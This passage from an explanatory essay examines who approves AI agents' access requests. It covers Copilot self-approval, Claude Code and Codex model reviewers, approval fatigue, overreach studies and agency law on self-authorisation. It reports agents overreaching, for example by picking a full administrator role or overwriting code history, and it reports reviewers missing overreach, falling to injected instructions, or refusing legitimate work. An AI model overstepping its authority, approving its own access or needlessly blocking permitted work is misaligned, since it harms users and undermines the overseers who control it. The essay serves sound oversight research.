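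The result is strongest for the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and the lack of checking explained less of it. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so the study can't show whether reviewers from another vendor would have done better. Also, none of the agents was asking for access.

If requesters of access behaved the same way, though, adding an approver could leave a company worse off. Suppose the billing agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% because it relies on the approver. With q at 0.10 and r at 0.3, the company would grant too much access on about 2.2% of requests, compared with 2% with no approver.

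The safety lead role doesn't fit well with separation of duties, because an agent that may change any file can also change the work it is supposed to check. A company could keep the useful part of the role by naming an approver who is accountable for the outcome of each grant and can refuse it, but can't file requests or use the access.

### GitHub's approval rules

GitHub has had to decide who counts as a second party when an AI model writes code. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges the change into the main code. Authors can't approve their own pull requests. But if a person asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to make a change, Copilot is the author on record, so the person could pass for an independent reviewer.

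GitHub closes this gap by not counting that person's approval, in effect treating the person and Copilot as one party. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer must approve the pull request before that person can merge it. Older GitHub documentation said more plainly that the person who asked for the change may approve it, but the approval won't count towards the required number.

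Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's review count as a required approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that the setting is off by default and that administrators can choose which files it covers. If someone adds code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

GitHub does not specify in that announcement whether Copilot's approval counts on a change that Copilot wrote. In another announcement, GitHub extended Copilot's full reviews to pull requests from Copilot's coding agent, but that concerns reviewing the code, not approving it. The question matters most for a project that requires only one approval. If Copilot's approval counts there, a person could ask for a change that Copilot then writes and approves. The rule against counting the person's own approval would still apply, but no second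 person would have to approve the change.

Copilot's approval would also add less than a new reviewer's, because Copilot would already have reviewed the work. According to @IT's *「AIが書いたコードはAIにレビューさせる」 GitHub Copilot コーディングエージェントがアップデート* (2026), a Japanese trade report, the coding agent runs Copilot's review on its own work and makes corrections before it opens a pull request.

Whether this would be self-approval depends on who controls the reviewer. Copilot's reviewer takes its custom instructions from the proposed version of the code, which GitHub says lets developers try out new instructions before adopting them. The author of a change can therefore write some of the instructions for its review, which is one way to control the reviewer. Administrators can limit this problem by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

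Some projects can require more approvals instead. Cloud Wars, a technology news site, describes an option under which a project that normally requires two approvals requires three for changes that people request from Copilot through Microsoft Teams. The site presents this as a way to keep a person involved, but the extra approval guarantees that only if Copilot can't give it.

Anthropic more openly lets its model approve its own changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that, with Claude Ship, Claude can write, review and approve a change if the team's written policy permits it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* reports that Anthropic's own Claude Code team requires no human approval for low-risk changes, one for medium-risk changes and two for high-risk ones. A model assigns the risk level, so its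 rating determines whether a person must approve the change.

Anthropic reports that the number of changes this team merged more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. The team also relies on automated tests and gradual releases, so the improvement can't be attributed to the approvals alone. The comparison with access requests is also imperfect, because a team can reverse a bad code change, but if a model wrongly lets an agent read a customer database, withdrawing the permission doesn't undo the reading.

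### Human colleagues are correlated too

A defender of model reviewers could reply that human approvers don't meet this standard of independence either. Two colleagues in the same department often have the same training, read the same summary and answer to the same manager. Each may also be reluctant to embarrass the other by refusing a request.

This is largely right. Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, well below the 0.77 for the three models. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from separate research. The human figure also isn't very reassuring, since 146 of the 200 excessive requests in the access example got through at a correlation of 0.3.

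People's judgments may also be becoming less independent as they consult the same models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, concludes that reviews of the same paper have become less independent, in content as well as wording. The study doesn't establish that AI models caused the change. But if an approver pastes each request into a chatbot and follows its advice, the model is making the decision under a person's name, and it may be the same model that made the request.

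A human approver isn't necessarily independent, but can have advantages over a second copy of the requesting model. A company can choose someone from another department with a different manager, and that person can phone the finance manager to ask what a billing agent is for. People also differ from each other, so a mistake that one pair of colleagues would miss may be obvious to another pair. If one model reviews every request in a company, any blind spot it shares with the requesting agents affects all those requests.

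A company can test how independent each candidate approver is by giving it and the requester the same tasks, for which the company already knows the right level of access, and counting the tasks that both get wrong. With the error rates used above, two independent parties would both be wrong on about 2 tasks in 1,000, and two whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would both be wrong on about 15.

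## How well models and people approve requests

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming tools, can send an agent's requests to a model reviewer instead of a person. Both companies have published figures on how well their reviewers decide, and Anthropic has also compared its reviewer with people.

### What the two reviewers decide

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. By 12 November, auto mode was the usual starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

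Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most of the project it is working on without review. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists dozens of actions that the reviewer refuses by default, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, granting permissions on a cloud account and approving the agent's own code changes. A user can lift many of these refusals by asking for the action, so the reviewer has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it.

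Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval to go outside those limits. With Auto-review on, a separate Codex agent approves or denies these requests. According to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, the reviewer is meant to stop the requesting agent from sending private data to untrusted places, searching for credentials, weakening security or destroying data.

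Codex's reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the agent's actions and their results. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

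In Anthropic's tests of alternative designs, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had authorised, when it could read the agent's messages and results. It missed the least overreach when it saw only the agent's actions, but it then refused things that users had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job by a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

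A single refusal doesn't always reach a person. The agent usually learns why the reviewer refused and looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Some requests go straight to the user, such as Codex's requests to control another application on the user's computer. If Claude Code's reviewer gives no readable answer, the software refuses the action.

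### Who approved after a "reviewer swap"

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Switching it on changes the approver but not the sandbox, so the agent needs approval for the same actions as before.

Turning on Auto-review grants the agent nothing by itself, but each approval that follows does, because it lets the agent do something the sandbox would have stopped. The user who turned on Auto-review approved the reviewer once, in advance, and the reviewer model then approved the action. A log that names the user as the approver of that action is wrong, since the user may never have heard of it. The agent didn't approve its own action either, as long as it doesn't control the reviewer.

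Sometimes a person and a model both take part in approving a request. When the reviewer model in Codex refuses an action, the user can approve one retry of that action. The reviewer then decides again, knowing about the user's approval, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. If the action goes ahead, both the user and the model have approved it. In Claude Code, some refusals stand whatever the user writes. To allow the action, the user has to leave auto mode and approve it by hand, in which case only the user has approved it.

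### The August 2026 comparison

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

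The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. These figures are enough to fill in a complete table:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
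| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company let either the person or the model stop a command, the two together would miss 110 dangerous commands. The person alone missed 910 and the model alone missed 116, so adding the person to the model would catch only six more. Their errors were close to independent, with a correlation of about 0.09, but the person still added little because they missed 86% of dangerous commands.

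If the person could overrule the model, the result would be far worse. If people decided as they did in the study, all 800 commands that only the model blocked would run. But they might take more care over a request if they knew the model had refused it.

Testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Even a person who kept blocking about 17% would still miss about 96 of the 116 commands the model missed, if their errors were independent of the model's.

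Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran this study itself. With 1,053 testers, chance can't explain such a wide gap, but the set-up may have affected it. The testers were not protecting their own code and nothing they approved could do harm, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system. But they knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful.

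A bigger limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. The study measured whether an approver notices danger, but most access requests are harder to judge. For example, an approver may have to decide whether the user has agreed to a deletion that would be fine in another task. The announcement also gives no figure for how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in these sessions, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March figures partly fill this gap. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, an earlier version of the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

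### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are routine. OpenAI's model reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it decides, and nobody attributes that to fatigue. The contrast with plans suggests that people read what they find worth reading, but a user may reject a plan only because they want a different approach. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% is better evidence of fatigue, because they should have blocked every command counted in those figures.

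Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

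People may not know how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent. They readily noticed visible failures, but often missed defects that produced no visible sign of failure and remained confident. An excessive permission is usually this second kind of defect, because the task still succeeds.

Many users avoid the prompts by giving very broad standing approvals. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking. It says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. (It is unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules.) 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask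 again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports belong to both groups.

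Auto mode suspends the broadest standing approvals while it is on, so the commands they covered go to the model reviewer. Users who had turned off all checks therefore get a reviewer where they had none. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Sending difficult requests back to a person

A company might have the model refer only doubtful requests to a person, hoping to combine the model's consistency with the person's judgment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people from outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The assistant tried, for example, to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

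Participants in one group decided on every action and approved 40% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other 10 to participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved 46% of those seven.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore had to decide on most of the overreaching actions themselves, and they approved 67% of those. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

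The groups were small, and Yan later added participants to the third without random assignment. The second group's result still matters for products that fall back on human approval. After Claude Code's reviewer refuses three actions in a row, the user starts getting prompts again, and these requests are more likely than usual to deserve refusal. A user who has learned to click "yes" is less likely to notice the difference.

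People who decided every request in Yan's study blocked about 60% of overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a longer series. The studies also used different people and different kinds of bad request, so neither figure is a general rate of human error.

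Some of the approvals in Yan's study were arguably not errors. In the group that decided everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do. A traveller is entitled to decide that the call, or even the lounge pass, is a good idea after all, and their approval then gives the agent authority it didn't have before. Unless someone has given a model reviewer the power to make such choices, it can only work out whether the user has already agreed.

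### What Codex's reviewer approved

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode, but an automated reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

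Trębacz and colleagues call this snapshot illustrative and note that the proportions depend on how an organisation sets up its sandbox. The snapshot shows how rarely the reviewer interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were correct. Their main measure of usability was how often the reviewer accepted requests that users had approved, which is weak evidence of good judgment when users approve almost everything.

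The safety test used partly synthetic cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the synthetic overreach cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. If it did equally well on real requests, and all seven of its refusals among the 10,000 real actions were correct, it would have missed slightly less than one overreaching action. At that rate, it would miss about 750 in 10 million actions. Real overreach may be harder to recognise than the synthetic cases, which would make the number higher.

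### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

Anthropic's March report includes 52 real actions in which Claude overreached during an employee's work, and either the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The reviewer allowed 17% of them, or about nine.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite the shared history of a project's code, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Nor does approving one action mean the user has approved every later action like it.

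This is an error about authority. The reviewer understood what the action would do but misjudged whether anyone entitled to allow it had done so. Better knowledge of dangerous commands would not have helped. In the billing example, a reviewer could know what happens when an agent switches off backups and still wrongly conclude that the finance manager's question about the bill authorized it.

Part of the 17% miss rate comes from a trade-off Anthropic chose. The reviewer first makes a quick check, which missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check then reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. This reduced the blocks on harmless actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic said it had tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct the errors about consent, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

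With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that somebody noticed. If employees tended to overlook overreach that looked like something they had asked for, the sample would leave out the cases that reviewers find hardest.

Anthropic's current documentation sets narrow rules for what counts as consent. To lift a refusal, the user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Permission to overwrite history, for example, is not enough without a detail such as which branch of the code it affects. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. If the user writes "don't push", the agent can't lift the ban by deciding for itself that a condition has been met. But the ban exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation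 to save space, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold.

Consent is also harder to trace when one agent gives work to another. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the agent that created it, but they look like a user's instructions if the reviewer sees only the sub-agent's work. Claude Code therefore checks each task before the agent hands it over, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote.

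In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. Auto mode, the reviewer, blocked the role because it didn't match the request. The reviewer in the billing example granted the administrator role in response to almost the same request. In the Anthropic incident, the user had specified read-only access, which the role clearly exceeded. If the user had asked Claude to "sort out billing access", the reviewer would have had much less to compare the role with. The incident is one of three successes that Anthropic chose to publish, and Anthropic did not say how many excessive roles the reviewer has allowed.

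In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge permission by keeping the action the same and changing only the evidence that it was allowed. A refund might be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has withdrawn it. Their main test had 40 actions, each with two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that always gave the same answer would get half of them wrong. Two of the eight reviewers got all 160 versions right. Another, designed to detect harmful content, allowed every lawful action but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

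The perfect scores suggest that some models can judge authority very well when the evidence is explicit. Jing and colleagues gave each reviewer a written policy and a clear statement of who had granted or withdrawn what. Claude Code's reviewer has to infer much of this from a conversation in which the user was thinking about the task, not permissions. A company could improve its approvals by recording grants explicitly, whichever model it uses.

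Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests taken from public examples for access-control software. The best model wrongly approved one and wrongly refused 10. Requiring a second model to approve as well prevented the wrong approval, but it also blocked 171 lawful requests that the first model had allowed. As in Anthropic's study, the second approver brought almost no benefit.

They also found that a blocked action doesn't always mean the reviewer decided against it. When they asked one small model for a detailed, structured answer, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 versions, depending on the run. The software blocked all of these, so anyone who counted only blocked forbidden actions would have thought the reviewer was very careful.

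### Evidence from real use and outside tests

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison draws on real work, but users chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier jobs. A model graded the harm, and the sample covered only users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If auto mode set off more false alarms, its percentage would fall even if it prevented no harm.

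Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic with synthetic attacks. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that neither the attacks nor the 7% represent ordinary use. Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation from the company Trajectory Labs, which exposed agents to material containing hostile instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when Claude models ran with no reviewer, so the agents themselves provided nearly all the protection. The reviewer appeared to matter more for Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

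An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode on harder requests, whose scope was deliberately ambiguous. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The researchers describe this as a different workload from the one behind Anthropic's 17% miss rate.

A person or model who reads a command before approving it may not know what it will do, because the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. To address this, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the copy to its earlier state.

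Replacing Claude Code's built-in reviewer with this system reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 tasks. Wu and colleagues, who were testing their own system, used non-Anthropic models as both the agent and the reviewer, so these are not error rates for auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

Their second test better separates strictness from knowledge, because it paired each harmful task with a harmless one in which the request and command looked identical. With the report, the reviewer blocked the command in 1% of the harmless tasks, down from 62% without it, and harmful outcomes fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer that lacks evidence can become more cautious only by refusing more legitimate work. The report can show that a command deletes three database tables, but someone still has to decide whether the user consented to that.

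### What an accuracy rate says about accountability

A miss rate helps show whether an organisation chose its approver sensibly. A company whose engineers had been clicking through hundreds of prompts a day could make a good case for handing approvals to a reviewer that blocks most dangerous commands. It would find it harder to justify letting the same reviewer grant administrator roles without further checks, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A company that knows the published miss rates also can't claim that an occasional bad approval was unforeseeable.

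The share of dangerous commands that a reviewer blocks is little help in judging a particular approval, because even a reviewer with no previous mistakes can make one, and a poor reviewer can approve something the user wanted. If a reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous commands lets an agent switch off the backups, an auditor will want to know whether anyone had authorised that change. To find out, the auditor needs the user's request, the evidence the reviewer had and the reason for its decision.

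Accuracy also doesn't determine who has to answer for the decision. The model in Anthropic's study did far better than the testers but, like the billing agent, it can't be punished. A person can, but someone who has just clicked through 50 prompts may be unable to remember the one that caused the damage, let alone explain why they approved it. If a company wants a person to answer for approvals, it has to send them few enough requests, with enough information about each, to make real decisions.

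## Whether an agent can enlarge its own authority

An agent's permissions determine what it can do in a computer system, while its authority is what it is entitled to do. The billing agent had the authority to read the cloud bill before it had permission. Later, its administrator role gave it permission to switch off the database backups, but not the authority to do so. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), legitimate authority originates with the person whose request or data started the work.

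An agent can certainly enlarge its permissions, for example by editing a policy that limits them. The argument that it can't enlarge its authority has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Authority over a resource starts with a principal who is entitled to control it, and reaches an agent only through something the principal says or does.
2. An agent's own statement or approval is not something the principal says or does.
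3. Therefore an agent cannot create authority by claiming it or approving it.

The second premise is easier to doubt, because a principal can arrange for an agent's statements to count as the principal's own. Courts have addressed this in disputes over employees who agreed to deals they had no authority to make.

### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines an agent as having actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the agent picks the one the principal didn't mean, the agent still acted with authority. But an agent told to "get me last month's bill" can't reasonably take that as an instruction to stop the backups.

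Actual authority can also end while the permission continues. It ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the billing agent keeps its role after delivering the bill, it can still open the billing records, but the manager's request no longer justifies that access.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone may act for a principal, if that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. If a company makes someone its sales manager and lets them sign orders, it may have to honour an order that it had privately told them not to sign. The sales manager has still done wrong, because an agent has a duty to the principal to stay within actual authority.

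Both kinds of authority depend on the principal's conduct. According to the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency* (2025), a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

The cloud provider in the billing example is in a similar position to the sales manager's customer. The company had set up its account so that anyone with an administrator role could change the backups, and the provider could reasonably rely on that. This may settle a dispute between the company and the provider, but it doesn't show that the agent was entitled to make the change.

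### The self-authorising agent

English lawyers call someone who tries to create their own authority a self-authorising agent. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided the leading case, *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)*, in 1986.

In 1980, the gas-trading company Mundogas was selling a ship, and the buyers would take it only if Mundogas hired it back for three years. Harald Magelssen, Mundogas's chartering manager, had authority to agree to the sale but not to the hire, and he knew he could never get that authority. A shipbroker who was part of the fraud falsely told the buyers that Magelssen had obtained special approval, and Magelssen signed the three-year hire. Mundogas believed it had hired the ship for only 12 months. It tried to return the ship in 1982, after hire rates had fallen, and the buyers' company, Armagas, sued over a contract that should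 have earned it at least $12.6 million.

The trial judge decided that Magelssen had no apparent authority to agree to the hire, but did have apparent authority to report that Mundogas had approved it. Robert Goff, a judge in the first appeal, called this an "extraordinary distinction", because an agent who could not bind the company by claiming to have authority could bind it by claiming to have gone back and obtained authority. The House of Lords agreed with Goff. Armagas needed to show that Mundogas's responsible management had said or done something to suggest that Magelssen had authority, and Magelssen's own claims were not enough.

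*First Energy v Hungarian International Bank*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1993, is harder to reconcile with the argument. First Energy replaced old heating systems and needed a bank to finance its customers' instalments. The senior manager of the bank's Manchester office told First Energy that he couldn't approve a credit facility of the size it wanted. He later wrote to First Energy offering to finance three projects, and it accepted. The bank's senior management then decided not to finance them.

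The bank lost. According to the Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter note *First Energy (U.K.) Ltd. v. Hungarian International Bank Ltd*, the trial judge relied on apparent authority to communicate that the bank had approved the offer, not on apparent authority to make it. The Court of Appeal upheld this. Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that a decision for the bank would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and their customers negotiate in practice (Magrath, *Law Report*, 1993).

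The manager couldn't approve the deal, but he could bind the bank by telling the customer that it was approved. The rule that head office must approve large facilities therefore gave the bank little protection, because the manager it restricted also told customers whether head office had approved.

Lawyers have disagreed about the decision ever since. Koh and Bull (2012), in *Agency and partnership law [2011]*, write that it appears to get round the rule in *Armagas*, and quote another scholar on the "razor-edge thinness" of the difference between the two cases. The Singapore Court of Appeal criticised the decision most fully in *Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken AB (Publ), Singapore Branch v Asia Pacific Breweries* (2011). The judges argued that an agent's report of the principal's approval differs from other statements about a deal, such as a description of the goods, because it commits the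 principal. The right to make the report therefore amounts to the right to make the deal. Either the bank had given its manager that right, in which case he did not authorise himself, or it hadn't, and he could not acquire it by making a false report.

The better reading seems to be that the bank had given the manager that right, because all three judges in *First Energy* considered their decision consistent with *Armagas*. On that reading, the bank was responsible because it had put the manager in charge of the office through which customers learned its decisions. Watts, in *The Agency Law Decisions of Lord Sumption*, calls such a person a "communicating agent" and analyses the concept in a later case, *Kelly v Fraser* (2012).

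Companies that automate approvals can easily create a communicating agent by accident. If the software opens the customer database whenever the triage agent posts "approved by security", the triage agent can open the database, even if its listed permissions cover only reading requests and writing recommendations. The agent would not be entitled to post a false approval, but the company's software would open the database if it did.

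### Evidence that comes from the requester

The Singapore case also shows how a careful check can fail. Chia Teck Leng, the finance manager of a brewery, used board resolutions with forged signatures to borrow from foreign banks in the company's name, and kept the money. An officer at one bank noticed that a resolution covered only deposits, not borrowing, and asked Chia for a new one. He brought her another forgery the next day. In more than four years, that bank's staff never spoke to anyone at the brewery senior to Chia.

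The court found that the brewery had not given Chia apparent authority to report its approval. The bank officer had read the resolution closely, but she then asked Chia, whose authority was in question, for the missing approval. A model acting as reviewer makes the same mistake if it finds an agent's evidence of approval incomplete and asks the agent for the rest.

In *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025), an English Court of Appeal case, a customer paid Nigerian currency worth about $10 million to Ashay Mervyn, who presented himself as head of global markets at the currency firm JNFX. The customer never received the dollars he was owed in exchange. Lord Justice Nugee noted that "you cannot confer authority on yourself", but JNFX still had to compensate the customer for that contract because its directors had let Mervyn deal with clients on its behalf. One of them had also confirmed the commitment by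 email when the customer insisted on hearing from a director.

The rule also applies to outsiders. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes a 2025 dispute over aircraft engines in which a buyer paid a fraudster instead of the seller. The buyer could not hold the seller to the deal, because the seller had done nothing to suggest that the fraudster acted for it. Similarly, an AI agent that finds an administrator's password can use the administrator's permissions but does not gain the administrator's authority.

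### What the legal analogy supports

Software is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which both consent to one acting for the other. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. So although Mundogas might have sued Magelssen for exceeding his authority, the company can't sue the billing agent for doing the same.

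Several parts of agency law don't transfer to software. Actual authority depends on what an agent reasonably believes, and it is doubtful that a model has beliefs in the sense the law requires. A company can instead ask how a reasonable person would read the instructions the model received. Software also has no legal duties, including the duties of loyalty and obedience that a human agent owes. Whether a company must honour a promise made by its software to an outsider depends on statutes and court rulings that may not use agency law.

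The argument about the source of authority does transfer to AI agents, because it depends on what the principal says or does. Armagas lost because Mundogas had not said or done anything to suggest that Magelssen could agree to the hire. If a program had sent the same false assurance, Mundogas's management would still have said nothing. The analogy therefore supports the limited conclusion that an agent can't create authority by claiming it if a person in its position couldn't.

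### Why delegated authority may only shrink

Computer security has a similar rule for authority that passes through several agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call it attenuation, and require each delegation in a chain to narrow what the next agent may do. At the least, a sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of its delegator's, and the task limits them again. In symbols, the authority of the last agent in the chain is

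P ∩ D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ ∩ T

where P is everything the principal is entitled to do, each D is what one delegation covers, and T is what the task requires. The symbol ∩ keeps only what the sets on both sides have in common. Another delegation can therefore leave the agent's authority unchanged or reduce it, but never add to it.

Suppose the billing agent creates a sub-agent to add up the storage charges:

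| Step | What this step covers | Authority that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Bills, invoices and payments | Bills, invoices and payments |
| Delegation to the billing agent | Reading bills and invoices | Reading bills and invoices |
| Task | Reading last month's cloud bill | Reading last month's cloud bill |
| Delegation to the sub-agent | Reading storage charges | Reading the storage charges on last month's bill |

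The first row doesn't include authority over the backups, so no later step can grant it. If the billing agent approves an administrator role for itself, the software adds the role to the agent's permissions, but the agent's authority is still only what the table shows. Self-approval breaks the rule because the agent can now do things that nobody earlier in the chain was entitled to pass on. The agent could also break the rule by giving its sub-agent the administrator role.

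Attenuation limits the authority passed down a chain, but an agent's total authority can still grow over time. If an engineer responsible for the backups later asks the billing agent to change the backup schedule, the agent gains authority it didn't have before. This doesn't break the rule, because the new authority comes from the engineer and starts a new chain.

The power to grant access is separate from access itself. A security administrator may be allowed to give the payroll team access to salary records that the administrator can't read, because the company owns the records and has delegated to the administrator a power to grant access under certain conditions. The subset rule applies to that power. If the administrator lets a model decide some of the requests, the model can't have a wider power to grant access than the administrator has.

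A company can permit a limited form of self-approval. For example, it could let the billing agent give itself read access to any cloud bill for up to an hour. The agent would decide its own requests, but it wouldn't enlarge its authority, because the company had already set the limit. For anything beyond that limit, the agent would have to ask someone else. The company could still regret the arrangement if the agent opened bills it had no need to see.

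How strict such a limit is should depend on what the agent could do with the access. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database, need stricter limits than reversible ones. Switching off backups is easy to undo, but if the database fails while they are off, the company can't recover data added since the last backup.

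Software can enforce part of the rule. Ibrahim and Li designed a layer on top of a company's existing access rules that allows an action only if both those rules and the agent's delegation permit it. In the billing example, the administrator role would satisfy the access rules, but the delegation would not cover the backups, so the software would refuse the change. This works only if someone has turned the manager's request into a list of permitted resources. If a model writes that list and mistakenly includes the backup settings, the software will allow the change.

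Surapani and colleagues point out that chains of delegation can also branch and merge in systems with many agents. If the finance manager lets an agent read bills and the security team lets the same agent change access settings, neither delegation breaks the rule, but the agent holds a combination that neither principal chose. The company can prevent this by requiring the agent to act under one delegation at a time, so that it can't use the security team's delegation to get something for the finance manager.

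### If the company appointed the reviewer

A defender of model reviewers might accept all of this and still say that the administrator role was properly authorised. The company chose the model reviewer and told it to decide requests, so on this view the reviewer's approvals are the company's and no agent authorised itself.

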